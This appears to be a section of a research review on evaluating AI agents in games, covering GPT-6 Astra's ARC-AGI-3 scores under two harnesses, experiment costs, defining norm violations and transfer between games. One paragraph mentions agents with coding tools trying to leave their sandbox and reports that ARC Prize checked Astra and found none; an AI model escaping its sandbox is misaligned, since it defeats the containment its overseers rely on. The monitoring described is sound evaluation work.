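### The two scores of GPT-6 Astra

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two record scores for OpenAI's new model, 62.7% and 99.9%. Both were measured on the same private set of 55 games, but with different harnesses, the software that passes the screen to the model and the model's moves back to the game.

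With the standard harness, Astra can carry forward the notes it writes. The provider adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue. The table shows how scores and costs vary with the amount of reasoning the model's settings allow.

| Reasoning setting | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, provider adapter |
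|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The two headline scores also use different reasoning settings, but this hardly matters. At the "max" setting, changing only the harness raises the score from 62.7% to 98.6%. More reasoning helps a lot with the standard harness but very little with the other.

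The likely explanation is memory. In a game with known rules, a player can often work out a good move from the current screen. In ARC-AGI-3, the screen doesn't show the rules the agent has discovered, so the agent has to remember them or discover them again. OpenAI had described this problem in July, when it examined GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at that time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and condensing old messages raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while producing about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in a test that favours its models, but Astra's results with ARC Prize's own adapter support the same explanation.

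Which score to use depends on the comparison. The standard harness tests every company's model under the same conditions, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, although Sol's score came from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general features available to all of a company's customers but rejects software made for this benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He concedes that using different settings for different companies can make comparisons unequal.

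With the adapter, Astra at the "max" setting needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure. It does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, because the games cover a narrow range of situations with fixed rules and definite goals.

Researchers disagree about how much of the early difficulty was visual. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five text games modelled on public ARC-AGI-3 games that replace the grid with short strings of characters. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on the private games at launch, completed every level. This suggests that the model could discover rules but had trouble reading the grid. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that perception was not the limit, because Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% in one game with the original grid once it had a better harness. But a harness with coding tools can help a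 model read a grid as well as reason about it, so this result doesn't settle the question. The text games are also imperfect evidence, since some of the original puzzles are spatial and could not be copied exactly.

### The cost of a controlled experiment

Harder games make the experiments in the earlier sections more expensive. Astra's run with the standard harness cost about $475 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per attempted game, plus $5 for each one they completed. Repeating that run 30 times, as Tosch and colleagues did for every altered starting position in Breakout, would cost over $780,000. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a cheaper set-up that scored 99.0% for $400, but the result is self-reported and comes from the public games, which are easier and open to anyone who designs a harness. In NetHack, Fox and colleagues allowed up to 20,000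 actions per game in batches of at most 30, so one full-length game takes at least 667 requests to the model.

Changing only one thing is also harder. Suppose a researcher removes one monster from a NetHack dungeon and keeps the seed. If the game draws all its chance events from one series of random numbers, every later fight and discovery may turn out differently. The agent's new behaviour could be a response to the missing monster or to any of the other changes. The researcher can average over many games, but each game is long.

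A researcher can use a smaller version of a hard game. MiniHack applies NetHack's rules to short tasks such as corridors and mazes, with 33 actions and about 100 steps per task in the suite that *AutoMem* uses. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* uses MiniHack because failures are easier to interpret there. A researcher can also make a game hard in only one respect, as the designers of ARC-AGI-3 did. Their games are deterministic, and they built their engine to run at 1,000 frames per second or more, so in principle an experimenter could alter the games much as Toybox alters Breakout.

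Violations are also harder to define. The Pac-Man program reports each eaten ghost as a single event. In NetHack, a ban on stealing from shops is harder to specify because a pet can carry goods out of a shop for its owner, and the game doesn't treat this as theft. The researcher has to decide whether this breaks the ban, and whether it matters that the player trained the pet to do it. In StarCraft II, a general ban on destroying the opponent's forces would rule out normal play. In ARC-AGI-3, any norm has to mention an object or event, which tells the agent something it was supposed to find out.

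Agents with coding tools can also misbehave outside the game, for example by trying to leave the sandbox, the closed environment where their programs run. A count of events inside the game would not include such attempts. ARC Prize gave Astra the tools from *PRO-LONG*, looked for such attempts, and reports no evidence of any.

### Whether findings from simple games carry over

Despite these practical advantages, what researchers learn from arcade games may not hold for harder ones. The evidence is mixed and depends on what is supposed to carry over.

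Many of the agents that Blüml and colleagues tested lost most of their score when one feature of the game they had trained on changed, so there is little reason to expect an Atari policy to work in NetHack.

DreamerV3 succeeds in both Atari games and Minecraft with the same settings. But success in one kind of game doesn't guarantee success in another, even on the same console. MuZero scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare, despite its high median score across 57 Atari games. Testing a method only on games with frequent rewards doesn't test its ability to explore.

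Harnesses also help in some games and not others. *ARC-AGI-3* describes an early trial in which researchers developed harnesses on three of the public games and then ran them on the full public set. In a variant of TR87, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. In BP35, the model scored 0% with and without it. Neither game was among the three used for development, so the harness did help in one new game. The paper's conclusion that gains on familiar games do not carry over to new ones is therefore too strong for this example.

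The most direct comparison between two sets of unfamiliar games comes from Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of puzzle games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5's gain over its predecessor was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, but in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below the older model. Ning says this pattern would fit a model trained on many games of the same type, though his test cannot show what data Anthropic used.

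If Ning is right, a high score in harder games, as in arcade games, can depend on familiarity with the type of game. *ARC-AGI-3* gives a similar example from the earlier, non-interactive ARC puzzles, in which numbers stand for colours. Gemini 3's reasoning used the correct colour code although the prompt had not mentioned it, which suggests that the model had seen such puzzles in training.

All of this evidence concerns skill. Obedience to a norm could transfer better or worse than skill, because an agent may keep its ability to play but lose the restriction, or keep the restriction but play badly. MiniHack and NetHack share their rules, so they would suit a test of this. A researcher could train an agent to leave peaceful creatures alone in MiniHack's small rooms, then count its attacks and its chances to attack when it plays NetHack.
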